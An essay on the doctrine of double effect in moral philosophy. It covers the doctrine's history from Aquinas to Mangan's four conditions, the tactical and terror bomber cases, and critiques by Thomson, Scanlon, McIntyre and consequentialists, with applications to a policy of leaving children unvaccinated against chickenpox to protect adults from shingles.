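# The doctrine of double effect and policies that knowingly expose some people to infection to protect others

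## What does the doctrine of double effect say?

The doctrine of double effect is a principle in moral philosophy. It holds that a person may sometimes cause a grave harm as a foreseen side effect of pursuing a good end, even where it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to that end. For example, a government can leave children unvaccinated against chickenpox, which lets the virus keep circulating among them. On one hypothesis, contact with infected children renews adults' immunity and so delays or prevents shingles, a painful rash that the same virus causes when it reactivates later in life. Applying the doctrine to this policy requires deciding whether the children's infections are the government's means of protecting adults or only a side effect, and then whether the protection is worth the harm.

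The doctrine relies mainly on the distinction between an intended means and a side effect. An intended means is something the agent aims to bring about because it helps achieve the end. A side effect is a result the agent foresees but does not aim at, either as an end or as a means. The doctrine developed in Catholic moral theology, and many of those who now debate it are secular philosophers.

### Aquinas on self-defence

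Accounts of the doctrine usually start with the thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas and an article in his *Summa Theologiae* (part II-II, question 64, article 7), titled *Whether it is lawful to kill a man in self-defense?* in the English text at the online Christian library CCEL. The question was awkward for Aquinas because Augustine, whose authority he could not simply dismiss, had written that a private person may not kill a man to avoid being killed by him.

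Aquinas answers that one act can have two effects, only one of which the agent intends. The moral kind of the act depends on the intended effect, and the other effect is "beside the intention". A man who fights off an attacker intends to stay alive, which is natural to any living thing. If the attacker dies, the defender did not intend the death, so the defence is lawful. Aquinas adds that an act out of proportion to its end is wrong even when the intention is good, so a man who uses more violence than he needs does wrong. But nobody has to give up moderate self-defence to spare an attacker, since each of us owes more care to our own life than to someone else's.

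The article ends with an exception that later summaries often omit. Aquinas allows people who hold public authority to intend to kill if they do it for the public good, as when a soldier fights the enemy or an officer struggles with robbers. Even they sin if private hatred moves them. This founding text therefore forbids private persons to intend an attacker's death but partly exempts agents of the state.

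Scholars disagree about whether Aquinas's account of self-defense is the modern doctrine. Vicente Alonso argued in a 1937 dissertation that Aquinas used "intend" only of a person's final goal. On that reading, the defender may choose the attacker's death as his means of staying alive, so long as he does not want it for its own sake, whereas the modern doctrine forbids choosing a harm as a means. The Jesuit theologian Mangan reports this argument in *An Historical Analysis of the Principle of Double Effect* (1949) and answers it by citing Aquinas's exception for public authority. Aquinas says that the soldier intends to kill and refers the killing to the common good. The killing there is plainly a means, so "intend" must cover means as well as final goals. This is a good reply because Aquinas uses the word in both passages of the same article.

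A more difficult objection is that the attacker's death seems to save the defender, which would make the death a means. Kaczor (1998), in *Double-Effect Reasoning from Jean Pierre Gury to Peter Knauer*, thinks Aquinas had in mind a death that the defender risks, not one that is certain to follow. This reading helps answer the objection, because if a blow that only knocked the attacker down would have worked just as well, the death contributes nothing to the defence.

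Later writers took about six centuries to turn this single case into a general rule. Cardinal Cajetan, commenting on Aquinas at the start of the sixteenth century, explained that people intend their means as well as their ends, but do not intend what merely follows from them. His example was a doctor who intends to restore health by means of a drug but does not intend the weakness that the drug leaves behind. Over the next hundred years moralists applied the same reasoning to innocent people killed in war, to risking one's own life for a good cause, and to acts that someone else would take as an occasion for sin, but they treated each as a separate problem. In 1647 Domingo de Santa Teresa, one of the Carmelite theologians of Salamanca, discussed when one may permit illicit sexual pleasure and, as Mangan reads him, produced a rule that could apply to all of moral theology. The French Jesuit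 Jean Pierre Gury put such a rule near the front of his *Compendium theologiae moralis*, a manual first published in 1850 and reprinted many times, and other manuals followed him. Kaczor dates the phrase "principle of double effect" to the twentieth century.

The meaning of proportion in the doctrine changed over time. When Aquinas said that an act must be proportioned to its end, he meant that the defender may use no more force than the defence requires, which could be none if running away or talking would work. Gury required a proportionately serious reason for acting, serious enough that neither justice nor charity would oblige the agent to refrain. Kaczor shows from the manuals that by the middle of the twentieth century, writers took proportion to mean that the good effect must outweigh the bad one. An act can pass one of these tests and fail another. If shooting a thief is the only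 way to save a silver spoon, the shot uses no more force than the end requires, but saving the spoon does not outweigh the harm to the thief. Conversely, a policy may do far more good than harm and still do more harm than it needs to.

The *Catechism of the Catholic Church*, which the US bishops' conference (USCCB) publishes, still quotes Aquinas's passage to explain why lawful self-defence is not murder.

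### The four conditions

Mangan stated the modern rule in a form that philosophers still reproduce. A person may do something that will have a good and a bad effect if four conditions hold together:

1. The act in itself is good, or at least morally neutral.
2. The agent intends the good effect and not the bad one.
3. The good effect does not come about by means of the bad one.
4. There is a proportionately grave reason for permitting the bad effect.

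In the New Catholic Encyclopedia entry *Double Effect, Principle of* (1967), the theologian Francis Connell gives four conditions in the same order as Mangan, and the first is practically identical to Mangan's. The first condition is meant to keep the doctrine from excusing acts that are wrong whatever their effects, but it does not define "the act in itself". Murphy (2013), in *The Principle of Double Effect*, suggests reading the phrase as the type of act.

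Connell's second condition is more demanding than Mangan's. The agent may permit the bad effect but may not positively will it, and he should obtain the good effect without the bad one if he can. Mangan's list has no equivalent of that last clause, so a person could satisfy all four of his conditions, read strictly, while ignoring a safer way of reaching the same end, unless there is no longer a "grave reason" for permitting a harm once it is avoidable. Recent philosophers have expanded Connell's clause into a minimisation requirement, which obliges the agent to look for less harmful alternatives and to make some sacrifice to reduce the harm.

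Mangan and Connell word the third condition differently but mean much the same by it. Mangan asks only that the good effect not come by way of the bad. Connell asks that the good effect flow from the act "at least as immediately" as the bad effect, in the order of causes though not necessarily in time. If this meant counting causal steps, Connell's condition would be far stricter. When a bomb hits a munitions factory, people living next door die at once, while the military advantage comes later, through lost output, missing shells and a weakened army. The raid would fail a count of steps, but it meets Mangan's condition because none of those steps depends on a neighbour's death. Connell cannot have meant a count of steps, because he lists an air attack on an important military target among his examples of lawful acts. He also explains his phrase by saying that the good must come from the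 action and not from the bad effect, which is Mangan's condition.

A harm is a means to a good if the good depends on the harm, not merely because it comes first.

Mangan states the fourth condition simply as having a proportionately grave reason. Connell says that the good must be desirable enough to compensate for the bad, and that effects on society count for more than effects on one individual, and certain effects for more than probable ones. Gury had added that the reason must be stronger the closer the act is to the harm and the more likely the harm is to follow. These guidelines don't provide a formula, and the writers didn't claim that they did.

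Connell also observes that the first two conditions are general moral rules that apply to every action, and that only the third and fourth are specific to double effect. Contemporary writers on medical ethics often shorten the list accordingly. Aulisio's *Double Effect, Principle or Doctrine of* describes a version in which the agent must not be committed to intending the bad effect, either as an end or as a means, and must have a proportionate reason for bringing it about. The condition on intention takes priority, meaning that no amount of good makes up for failing it.

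### Two bombers

The standard illustration is a pair of wartime pilots. McMahan (2009), in *Intention, Permissibility, Terrorism, and War*, makes them as alike as he can. Both fight on the just side, make the same physical movements, and bomb the same military facility, destroying both it and the children's hospital next to it. Both raids lead to victory. The tactical bomber wants to destroy the facility because its loss will give his side a decisive advantage. The terror bomber wants to kill the children to frighten the enemy government into surrendering. He bombs the facility only because that is the best way to make an explosion big enough to bring down the hospital.

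The tactical bomber meets the first condition, assuming that attacking military targets in a just war is an acceptable type of act. Whether the terror bomber meets it depends on how his act is described. He does if the act is "bombing a military facility", but not if it is "killing children to frighten their government". If we accept the first description, we can distinguish the two pilots only by the remaining conditions.

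The second condition may not distinguish the two pilots. Both want victory, and neither wants the children's deaths for their own sake. Mangan takes this condition to be about the agent's ultimate end, and on that reading both pilots satisfy it. Connell's extra clause does require the tactical bomber to use a smaller bomb if it would destroy the facility and leave the hospital standing.

The third condition separates the two raids. In the tactical raid, the explosion destroys the facility, the enemy loses what it provided, and the war turns. The children's deaths are a side effect that does nothing to further the pilot's aim. In the terror raid, the explosion kills the children, their deaths frighten the government, and the government gives in. Without the deaths, the plan would not work. In a 1980 lecture for The Tanner Lectures on Human Values, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett proposed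 asking each bomber whether he would have been less likely to go through with the raid if he had believed that no civilians would die. The terror bomber has to say yes, while the tactical bomber can say no and might even have been relieved.

The example is designed so that both pilots get the same result on the fourth condition. The deaths and the victory are the same in both cases, so if the victory justifies the deaths in one, it does in the other. But the tactical bomber would fail this condition if the facility had little military value, however pure his intentions.

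The doctrine therefore permits the tactical raid if the military gain is important enough, and condemns the terror raid. Some philosophers object that the terror bomber does not strictly need the children to be dead, only to appear dead until the surrender. This is one form of the problem of closeness, the difficulty of saying when a harm is so closely connected to an intended means that it also counts as intended.

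Two pairs of medical cases appear almost as often. In the first, a pregnant woman has cancer of the womb. Catholic moralists allow the surgeon to remove the womb, foreseeing that the fetus will die, because removing the cancer saves her. They forbid an abortion to relieve dangerously high blood pressure because, they say, killing the fetus is then the means of saving her. In the second pair, one doctor gives morphine to relieve a dying patient's pain, foreseeing that it may hasten death, while another gives a lethal dose to end the pain by ending the patient's life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* points out that the factual premise of the morphine case is mostly a myth. Properly adjusted doses of opioids rarely depress breathing, and palliative care specialists do not expect them to hasten death. The example still illustrates the doctrine, but it does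 not reflect what usually happens in hospices.

### An absolute ban or a stronger justification

In the Catholic manuals, using harm as a means is always wrong, however much good it would do. Connell says that using a bad means to a good end is "never allowed", and Gury held that one may not even tell a lie to save a man's life. On this absolute version, the terror bomber may not kill the children to end the war early, or even to save a million people. The weighing in the fourth condition applies only to acts that have passed the third.

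Most secular defenders hold a milder view. Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, argued that the choices the doctrine disfavours are harder to justify, which leaves open that some are justified. Kershnar and Kelly quote his formula that harmful "direct agency" needs a stronger case than equally harmful indirect agency. Direct agency is Quinn's term for harming people by deliberately involving them in something because their involvement serves one's purpose. Fischer, Ravizza and Copp (1993), in *Quinn on Double Effect*, criticise Quinn's account but also state the doctrine as a comparison, on which there are stronger reasons against pursuing a good when the harm is an intended means to it than when the agent merely foresees the harm.

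Suppose that saving five people is enough to justify one death as a side effect. Under the absolute version, no number of people saved would justify the same death as a means. Under the comparative version, the number has to be higher than five, but the doctrine does not set it, so it could be fifty or five thousand.

The absolute version forbids a policy that harms some people as a means of protecting others, if the ban covers that kind of harm. Under the comparative version, defenders of the policy can still argue that the benefit is large enough to justify it. They need a stronger justification than they would if the harm were a side effect, but there is no settled way to say how much stronger.

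One school of Catholic writers went further and reduced the doctrine to weighing good effects against bad ones. According to Kaczor, the Jesuit Peter Knauer held that a bad effect counts as intended only when the agent lacks a proportionate reason for it. On that view, the second and third conditions add nothing to the fourth, and a terror bomber with a good enough reason does not "intend" the deaths. This gives up the distinction between means and side effects that the pair of bomber cases was meant to show.

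### Three misreadings

Showing that a harm was foreseen but not intended is only part of a defence under the doctrine, though people who invoke the doctrine in public argument often stop there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the example of a doctor who treats the pain of kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine. The doctor may intend only to relieve the pain, but the patient would have recovered, so relieving the pain does not justify the death. Similarly, a commander who calls civilian deaths a side effect must still explain why the target justified them and what he did to limit their number.

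People also abuse the doctrine more crudely, by relabeling a means as a side effect and claiming they were thinking of a nobler goal. *The Use and Abuse of Double Effect*, published in First Things, argues that it is nonsense to pretend that one does not intend the means one has chosen. A terror bomber who thinks about peace as he releases the bomb still intends the killing he has chosen as his means.

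People also confuse the doctrine with the distinction between doing harm, which is causing it, and allowing harm, which is failing to prevent it. Both bombers do harm, in the same way and to the same children, so whatever separates them morally must be something else. A person can also allow harm with or without intending it. In an example from McMahan, an enemy is about to murder an innocent man, and a bystander can stop it only by firing a gun whose recoil will break several of her bones. If she holds back to spare her bones, she allows a death that she foresees but does not intend. In a second version, she is generous enough that she would normally accept the broken bones, but she holds back because the dead man's organs could save several patients. She allows the same death, this time intending it as a means to save them. McMahan expects most people to find the second refusal wrong, even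 if they would excuse the first.

Quinn wrote separate papers on the two matters. In the second, also from 1989 and with the same main title, Quinn defends the view that harmful action is harder to justify than harmful inaction. Nye's definition of double effect in *Objective Double Effect and the Avoidance of Narcissism* covers both, since it includes "causing or allowing harm" as a means. So a government that leaves children unvaccinated is not exempt from the doctrine merely because it let a virus spread rather than spreading it, as it may have allowed the infections for the sake of what they would achieve.

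The difference between doing and allowing can also be surprisingly small. In The Tanner Lectures on Human Values, Bennett distinguishes them by counting the ways a person could have moved. If only a few of those movements would have led to the result, the person did it, and if nearly all of them would have, the person allowed it. By this test, someone who simply sends no money to a poor village allows its decline, while someone who telephones his accountant to stop a donation actively contributes to it. Bennett found no moral difference between the two, and took this as evidence that the distinction does not matter in itself. Others conclude that he drew the line in the wrong place. His test would also separate cancelling an order for vaccines from never placing one, but we cannot tell from either what the government was trying to bring about.

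The doctrine does not condemn every harm that serves as a means. Surgeons amputate legs to save lives. A dentist may prod a tooth until it hurts, because the pain helps her locate the problem. That pain is an intended means on any account, yet nobody thinks she has done wrong. When Gury wrote that one may never do evil for the sake of good, however slight the evil, he meant moral wrongs such as lying, not every injury to the body. In an earlier article of the same question, titled *Homicide* in English, Aquinas calls it praiseworthy to amputate a diseased limb that is corrupting the rest of the body.

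The amputation is easy to accept because it saves the life of the patient who loses the leg, and she has normally agreed to it. The comparison becomes dangerous when the "body" is a population. Aquinas extends it this way a few lines later, writing that a person is to the community as a part is to a whole, and so it is praiseworthy to kill someone whose sin makes him a grave danger to it. He applied this only to wrongdoers and allowed only rulers to act on it. A child with chickenpox has done nothing wrong, and if the infection spares an adult from shingles, the benefit goes to someone else.

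## Why should it matter whether a harm is intended?

Both bombers kill the same children, and the parents are not comforted to know that the tactical bomber would rather have missed the hospital. A defender of the doctrine has to explain why his raid is still easier to justify than the terror bomber's. Philosophers used to assume that some explanation existed. McMahan writes that a consensus in favour of the doctrine lasted until about forty years before his 2009 paper, and that by 2009 its supporters were probably a minority. As an editor of the journal *Ethics* between 2000 and 2007, he read a number of submissions by junior philosophers who dismissed it in a footnote. Consequentialists, who judge acts only by their consequences, had mostly rejected the doctrine all along. The consensus ended when philosophers who believe in individual rights, and in limits on what people may do for the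 greater good, began to reject it too.

### Anscombe and the ban on murder

The British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, a Catholic, thought that no absolute prohibition could survive without the distinction between intending and foreseeing. Anscombe (1961), in *War and Murder*, argues roughly as follows:

1. Some acts, such as murder, are wrong whatever happens if we refuse to do them.
2. Suppose that we answer for everything we foresee just as much as for what we aim at.
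3. Sometimes an innocent person will die unless we murder somebody else.
4. On that supposition, we are murderers even if we refuse.
5. The prohibition would then condemn us whatever we did, and we could only choose the lesser evil. So anyone who believes in absolute prohibitions must reject the supposition.

*The Ethical Relevance of the Intended/Foreseen Distinction According to Anscombe* (Cavanaugh, 2015) illustrates the argument with a story by the philosopher Bernard Williams. Soldiers are about to shoot twenty villagers, and their captain offers to release nineteen if Jim, a visitor, will shoot one. On Anscombe's view Jim must refuse. He foresees that the soldiers will then shoot all twenty, but their deaths are neither his aim nor his means, so he has murdered nobody. Cavanaugh treats this mainly as a point of logic. If refusing to murder could itself be murder, the rule against murder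 could forbid both committing a murder and refusing to commit it.

Jim's case gives the doctrine less support than it seems to. Jim must either kill one person or let twenty die, so the distinction between doing and allowing would also keep the rule consistent. Anscombe's distinction is harder to replace when every option involves doing something that will cause a death. A ban on any act that foreseeably kills an innocent person would rule out both the tactical raid and a vaccination campaign so large that a rare reaction was bound to kill someone. Limiting the ban to intended killing avoids both results.

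Moschella (2023), in *Contextualizing, Clarifying, and Defending the Doctrine of Double Effect*, makes the point more generally, using the "new natural law" theory of Germain Grisez, Joseph Boyle and John Finnis. According to this theory, life and health, knowledge, friendship and several other things are basic human goods, and none reduces to another. Choosing one good always means neglecting others. For example, if she spends the evening on her paper, her friendships suffer a little. Because nobody can avoid damaging basic goods as a side effect, an absolute rule can cover only intended damage, which anyone can avoid. In an example close to the policies at issue here, a medical researcher who deliberately infects people to watch a disease develop is pursuing knowledge, a real good, but completely disregards the subjects' health and lives.

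This is a good argument about what an absolute rule could cover, but it doesn't show that there are any absolute rules. Moschella gives two further reasons for treating intended harm as special. One is that we have complete control over what we choose, whereas the effects of our choices depend partly on outside causes and other people. I don't think this distinguishes the bombers, because the tactical bomber can avoid killing the children by staying on the ground.

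Her other reason is that our choices form our characters. Grisez wrote that a person who intends to kill accepts being a killer as part of who he is, while a person who only accepts a death as a side effect need not. Even if that is true, a victim could fairly ask why the killer's character should determine whether she may be killed.

Anscombe thought that Catholics had badly abused the doctrine. She argued that since the seventeenth century philosophers had treated intention as an inner act that people could produce at will, so they could make anything lawful with "a little speech" to themselves. Some moralists of that century allowed a servant to hold the ladder for his criminal master as long as he only meant to keep his job. In her own time, a schoolmaster told a Catholic boy that the victims of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had been in those cities by accident. Anscombe answered that people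 intend the means they choose, regardless of what they tell themselves.

### Nagel on being guided by evil

In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Thomas Nagel argues that if we aim at something, we must be ready to adjust our actions to bring it about. He also holds that harm to a person is a reason to act so as to avoid or reduce it. Someone who aims at a harm, even only as a means, is therefore ready to adjust his actions to bring about something he has reason to avoid. This argument does not require absolute prohibitions.

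In Nagel's example, you have had a car crash on a lonely road and need to get your injured friends to hospital. The only person nearby with a car is a frightened old woman who has locked herself in her bathroom. You could make her hand over the keys by twisting her small grandchild's arm. If the child doesn't scream loudly enough, you have to twist harder. But if you hurt the child by accident while searching for the keys, you have every reason to stop hurting him.

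Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2009) summarise the doctrine of double effect as a reason not to aim at harm, whether by doing it or by permitting it, which makes it relevant to policies that let people catch a disease. A health authority that relied on children's chickenpox to protect adults would have a reason to worry when fewer children caught it, whereas one that merely put up with the infections would be pleased.

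Nagel describes a real difference between the two attitudes, but he needs to explain why it makes an act harder to justify. A dentist who prods a sore tooth is also guided by pain, yet she does nothing wrong, presumably because the patient benefits and has agreed. So whether being guided by harm is wrong seems to depend on how the agent treats the person harmed.

### Treating people as available for use

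The Kantian argument starts from that relationship and assumes that people are not resources for others to use without their consent. Someone who harms people as a means treats them as resources, because their presence helps his plan. Unlike the tactical bomber, the terror bomber needs the children, so his victims have a complaint beyond the harm itself. Quinn describes such treatment as a morally offensive presumption "that the victim is available for one's purposes". The argument also explains why the dentist is innocent.

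In *Three Cheers for Double Effect*, Nelkin and Rickless (2014) defend a secular, comparative version of the doctrine. It covers cases in which a good can be achieved only if some people are harmed, no lesser harm would achieve it, and the agent foresees the harm. In these cases, they hold, harming people through direct agency requires a stronger justification than harming them indirectly, if everything else is equal. This version includes part of the minimisation requirement, because it applies only to the least harm that will achieve the good.

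They disagree with Quinn about which right underlies the doctrine. In his rationale, which they call a "dependent right", the objection to being used depends on the violation of some other right, such as the right not to be killed. They argue for an "independent right" not to be used in harmful ways, which doesn't depend on the violation of any other right.

Two cases from T. M. Scanlon's half of Scanlon and Dancy's *Intention and Permissibility* show why it could matter whether a harm is intended. In the first, a hospital has enough of a drug to cure either five patients or one patient whose disease is more advanced. Giving the drug to the five is permissible. In the second, only the one patient needs the drug, but five others need organ transplants. The doctors could withhold the drug so that he dies and his organs save the five. Everyone Scanlon asked thought this would be wrong.

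Both times the doctors let the patient die by withholding a drug, so the distinction between doing and allowing cannot explain the difference between the cases. Scanlon gets the same result outside the hospital, with a motorist who could restart a stalled car carrying medicine to a dying patient. The motorist may leave that car to help another carrying medicine to five people, but may not leave it in order to make the patient's organs available.

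Frances Kamm, who also believes in strong individual rights, denies that victims have a right against being harmed for the wrong reason. If the tactical bomber is permitted to drop his bombs, the children will die whichever pilot flies, and the terror bomber's raid does nothing worse to them.

McMahan replies by extending his example of the bystander who would break her bones by firing her gun. She may let an enemy murder an innocent man rather than suffer the injury. But suppose she realises that the enemy might damage the man's organs, which could save several people. To preserve them, she accepts the broken bones and shoots the innocent man in the head herself. He would have died at the same time anyway, so on Kamm's reasoning he has no complaint. Yet most people think he has a right not to be killed by her.

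If people can have a right against being killed rather than left to die, even when they would die at the same time either way, they might also have a stronger right against being killed as a means. McMahan's example shows that Kamm cannot reject such a right merely because the victims would be no worse off, though it doesn't prove that the right exists. A consequentialist, who thinks that killing and letting die are equally bad in themselves, can reject both rights.

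A case devised by the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson raises another problem for the Kantian argument. A runaway trolley is heading for five people. You can turn it onto a side track that loops back to them, but the body of one person on the loop will stop it before it reaches them. Many people think you may turn the trolley, even though hitting him is what saves the five. Kamm suggests that you can turn it *because* it will hit him without *intending* that it hit him. Defenders of a comparative doctrine could instead say that saving five lives is enough to justify using one person, but they would then have to explain why most people think it wrong to save the same five by pushing someone in front of the trolley.

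### The malicious doctor

Thomson's main objection is that all these arguments attach intention to the wrong thing. Suppose a dying patient wants a drug that will relieve his terrible pain but also kill him. The only available doctor hates him and would enjoy his death. Under the doctrine, she may not give him the drug, so he has to go on suffering. The same follows if she cannot work out what she intends. "That cannot be right," Thomson wrote in 1999, as quoted in *Possible intentions and the doctrine of double effect* (Frugé, 2019). The doctor's malice shows that she is a bad person, but the patient should still get the drug.

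Kendal (2024), in *How the Doctrine of Double Effect Rhetoric Harms Patients*, offers a similar pair of cases about vaccination. One doctor vaccinates children to prevent disease, knowing the needle will hurt. Another gives the same injections because he wants to hurt the children. Kendal uses the pair to show why intention seems important when we judge doctors. It also illustrates Thomson's point, since parents would want a different doctor from the second one, but if he were the only one available, they would have no reason to leave their children unvaccinated.

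Thomson makes the same objection about the bombers. If a pilot asked whether he could bomb a military facility, he should consider the facility, the hospital and the likely results, and it would be strange to tell him to examine his own intentions. Scanlon imagines a prime minister whose air commander proposes a raid. It will destroy a munitions plant and kill civilians, and will probably also weaken public support for the war. The prime minister would not say that whether the raid is permissible depends on which of these effects the commander intends.

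Scanlon attributes the doctrine's appeal to a confusion between using moral principles beforehand, to decide what we may do, and using them afterwards, to judge how well someone decided. Intentions matter for the second use because they reveal what the person counted as a reason. Even here, Scanlon concedes a difficulty raised by Bennett. A person's ultimate goals clearly affect our opinion of him, but it is less clear whether it matters much that he chose a harm as a means rather than merely put up with it.

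The morphine case is an imperfect test of the doctrine because the malicious doctor wants the death as an end, whereas the dispute is mostly about means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also points out that if an earlier death would be good for the patient and he agrees to it, the death is a benefit, so a secular version of the doctrine does not apply. But neither point applies to the prime minister's case, because the civilians' deaths are plainly harms and would be a means to ending the war.

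McMahan has a better reply to that case. People deciding what to do usually haven't settled their intentions yet, so they can't find them by looking inward. If the terror bomber asks whether he may bomb the facility, he already has a reason in mind, and he might be asking whether he may act on it. Thomson agrees that terrorising the enemy does not justify killing the children, and McMahan concludes that the bomber may not act for that reason.

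Holton answers Thomson and Scanlon by considering moral resolutions. In war or after a terrorist attack, people may be tempted by policies such as torture that they would have rejected in a calmer moment, and an earlier resolution can help them resist. This gives people a practical reason to pay attention to what they intend. A commander who has resolved never to aim at civilians needs to know whether her plan involves aiming at them, as well as how many people it will kill.

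Scanlon's claim that the doctrine's defenders are confused has also been disputed. Wołk (2025), in *Thomas M. Scanlon's Critique of the Doctrine of Double Effect*, discusses two pilots invented by Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen. An altruistic terror bomber kills civilians solely to end the war and reduce total deaths, ignoring a payment he will receive. A selfish tactical bomber destroys a munitions factory solely for the payment and doesn't care about the civilians nearby. The altruist has better motives, but defenders of the doctrine still think his raid is the impermissible one, so they don't seem to be confusing a judgment of the pilot with a judgment of the raid.

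Scanlon also needs a way to tell the bombers apart without appealing to their intentions. His proposal, quoted in notes for Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2019* (2019), permits force in war only when it is very likely to bring a military advantage, such as destroying enemy combatants or war materials, and when the expected harm to civilians is minimal and proportionate. The notes question whether this rules out terror bombing, since getting the enemy to surrender is also a military advantage.

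His explanation of the transplant case has a similar gap. He says that the benefit to the five does not justify an exception to the duty to give the patient his drug. But saving five lives did justify an exception when the five needed the drug themselves. The obvious difference is that in the transplant case the benefit comes from the patient's death, which is a fact about how the plan works and is true whatever the doctors intended.

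### Intentions that someone could have

FitzPatrick (2003), in *Acts, intentions, and moral permissibility*, bases a version of the doctrine on facts of this kind. He argues that Thomson and others have misunderstood the role intention plays in it. On his view, permissibility depends on whether someone could act this way for a worthy enough end without intending anything illicit as a means, not on what this particular doctor intends. A decent doctor could give the same dose to relieve the pain, so the malicious doctor may give it too.

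On this view, the terror bomber in McMahan's pair may also bomb the facility, because the tactical bomber's reasons justify the raid. FitzPatrick accepts this result, but his doctrine still condemns bombing a residential district with no military target if the only possible justification depends on the residents' deaths. Nye similarly defends an "objective" doctrine in which our reasons do not depend on our actual intentions. These versions are easier to apply to a policy adopted by many officials with different motives.

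Frugé argues that FitzPatrick's version leads to a contradiction. If a possible good intention is enough to make an act permissible, a possible bad intention should be enough to make it impermissible. A doctor could give the lethal dose with either intention, so the same injection would be both permissible and impermissible. FitzPatrick can avoid this only by giving priority to good intentions, and Frugé sees no reason to do so.

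There does seem to be a reason why it matters whether a harm is intended. An act is permissible if there is a sufficient justification for it, and a bad justification does not cancel a good one, just as a faulty proof does not make a theorem false. The greater danger is that people will invent respectable purposes after the fact. To prevent this, the good that the act achieves without relying on the harm must be enough on its own to justify the harm. For example, a terror bomber cannot use the tactical bomber's justification, that the raid destroys a munitions plant, if the plant is derelict.

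### One principle or many exceptions?

Alison McIntyre argued in *Doing Away with Double Effect* (2001) that the doctrine groups together cases that have little in common, a criticism the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out in detail. Defenders of the doctrine say that a surgeon who performs a dangerous operation on a patient who would otherwise die, or a parent who throws a child from a burning building, foresees a risk of death without intending it. But both deliberately impose one risk to remove a greater one, and this is justified because the person put at risk is the one who stands to gain.

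A soldier who throws himself on a grenade to protect his comrades is another traditional example. He uses his body as a shield, which looks like a means of protecting them. If he pushed someone else onto the grenade, we would say that he intended the harm. The difference is that he sacrifices himself. Similarly, a patient's consent matters to pain relief, and the rules of war require commanders to warn civilians and, where feasible, move them away from military targets. The doctrine's four conditions do not include self-sacrifice, consent or these precautions.

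McIntyre gives a historical explanation for the appearance of unity. If we start with an absolute ban on causing death, we have to make exceptions for self-defence, risky surgery, tactical bombing and much else. Limiting the ban to *intentional* killing allows them all at once. But each exception may be justified for its own reasons, and the proportionality condition is vague enough to include any of those reasons.

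This is a strong objection to using the four conditions as a complete test. It is weaker against Nelkin and Rickless, who claim only that intention makes a difference when everything else is equal. They can agree that consent and warnings matter, and can give up some of the traditional examples. But they need cases that differ only in the intention or the role of the harm, and critics dispute whether the usual ones qualify. According to Moschella, Uwe Steinhoff argues that we react differently to the bombers because of other differences between them, and he sees no difference in permissibility when only intention differs. Scanlon's drug cases are harder to dismiss this way, though they also differ in how the five benefit.

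Moschella thinks the doctrine looks arbitrary because critics have removed it from natural law theory. She compares this to finding Newton's second law without knowing the physics around it. Wołk objects that institutions already use the doctrine without the theory. He cites the US Defense Department's *Law of War Manual* and American and British guidance on treating dying patients. The doctors and soldiers who follow these rules cannot all be expected to accept Moschella's account of the basic goods.

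### The consequentialist objection

Consequentialists reject the distinction more completely. In *Modern Moral Philosophy* (1958), quoted by Cavanaugh, Anscombe traced this position to the Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick, who denied that our responsibility for a consequence depends on whether we intend it or only foresee it. She coined "consequentialism" for the kind of theory that followed.

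The argument for Sidgwick's view is that if we foresee that an act will cause a harm, and could prevent the harm by not acting, then we control whether it happens. The victim loses just as much whether we wanted the harm, needed it or regretted it. If responsibility depends on knowledge and control, we are equally responsible in each case. We should then judge the two bombers alike, by whether any alternative would have had better results.

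Anscombe replies that some consequences are clearly not intentional. If I go to prison rather than do something wrong, I may know that I will lose my job, but nobody would say that I lost it intentionally. A consequentialist can accept this and still deny that the difference matters morally. The doctrine also doesn't excuse people from responsibility for side effects. In a 1939 pamphlet, Anscombe insisted that incidental deaths need a good important enough to justify them. The two sides disagree about whether intended harms need more justification than side effects do.

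Consequentialists can explain why we feel that intentions matter. Commanders who are allowed to kill civilians whenever they think it will shorten a war will probably do it too often, so a strong rule against it is useful. Nagel's answer, according to the MIT OpenCourseWare notes, is that we still feel bound by such rules in cases where following them is clearly not useful. This is weak evidence against the consequentialist explanation, because a deeply ingrained habit would feel the same. Consequentialists can also ask why, if murder is so terrible, I may not commit one murder now to prevent myself from committing two later.

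Their view implies that terrorism is justifiable in more cases than most people can accept. Some consequentialists accept this implication and distrust the intuitions against it. McMahan argues that critics such as Thomson and Kamm cannot do the same, because they themselves rely on intuitions about cases. Few intuitions are as widely shared as the belief that war can sometimes be right while terrorism is generally wrong. If these critics cannot explain that belief without appealing to intention, they have a problem by their own standards.

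### Which versions survive?

Wołk concludes that Scanlon's criticism is sound but affects only the absolute doctrine, since the philosophers who replied to him defended milder versions. This underestimates the problem for the milder versions. Frugé describes the morphine and bombing cases so that the benefit is enough to justify a foreseen death but not an intended one. In such cases, a comparative doctrine based on actual intentions also implies that the malicious doctor should withhold the drug. Thomson's objection therefore threatens both versions, unless permissibility is judged by something like FitzPatrick's test, which depends on the available justifications instead of the doctor's state of mind.

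The consequentialist objection applies to every version of the doctrine, including FitzPatrick's, because consequentialists deny that a harm is harder to justify when the good outcome depends on it. McIntyre's objection applies to anyone who treats the four conditions as sufficient, whether or not they think the ban on intended harm is absolute. Someone could accept McIntyre's objection and still count intention, or the causal role of the harm, as one consideration among several.

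Examples with very high stakes are a problem only for the absolute doctrine. McMahan says that most people would allow Jim to shoot one villager to save nineteen others when soldiers would otherwise kill all twenty. Anscombe has to forbid it. Frugé mentions an aide who stops a president from launching a nuclear missile, but only because the aide wants to annoy him. If annoying the president counts as a harm, the absolute doctrine condemns the aide, while under a comparative doctrine saving so many lives can be enough to justify the act.

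The version of the doctrine that compares justifications is therefore the easiest to defend, though its defenders must still answer consequentialists. Applying it also requires identifying which of a policy's benefits depend on the harm, which can be difficult even when everyone agrees about what the policy will cause.

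## How can an intended means be told from a side effect?

The terror bomber needs his victims only to seem dead until the enemy surrenders. Jonathan Bennett pointed out that, strictly speaking, the bomber therefore intends their bodies to lie still for a few weeks, and only foresees that they will stay that way permanently. By the same reasoning, an arsonist who burns down his house for the insurance does not intend to destroy it permanently, since he only needs it to be in ashes until the company pays.

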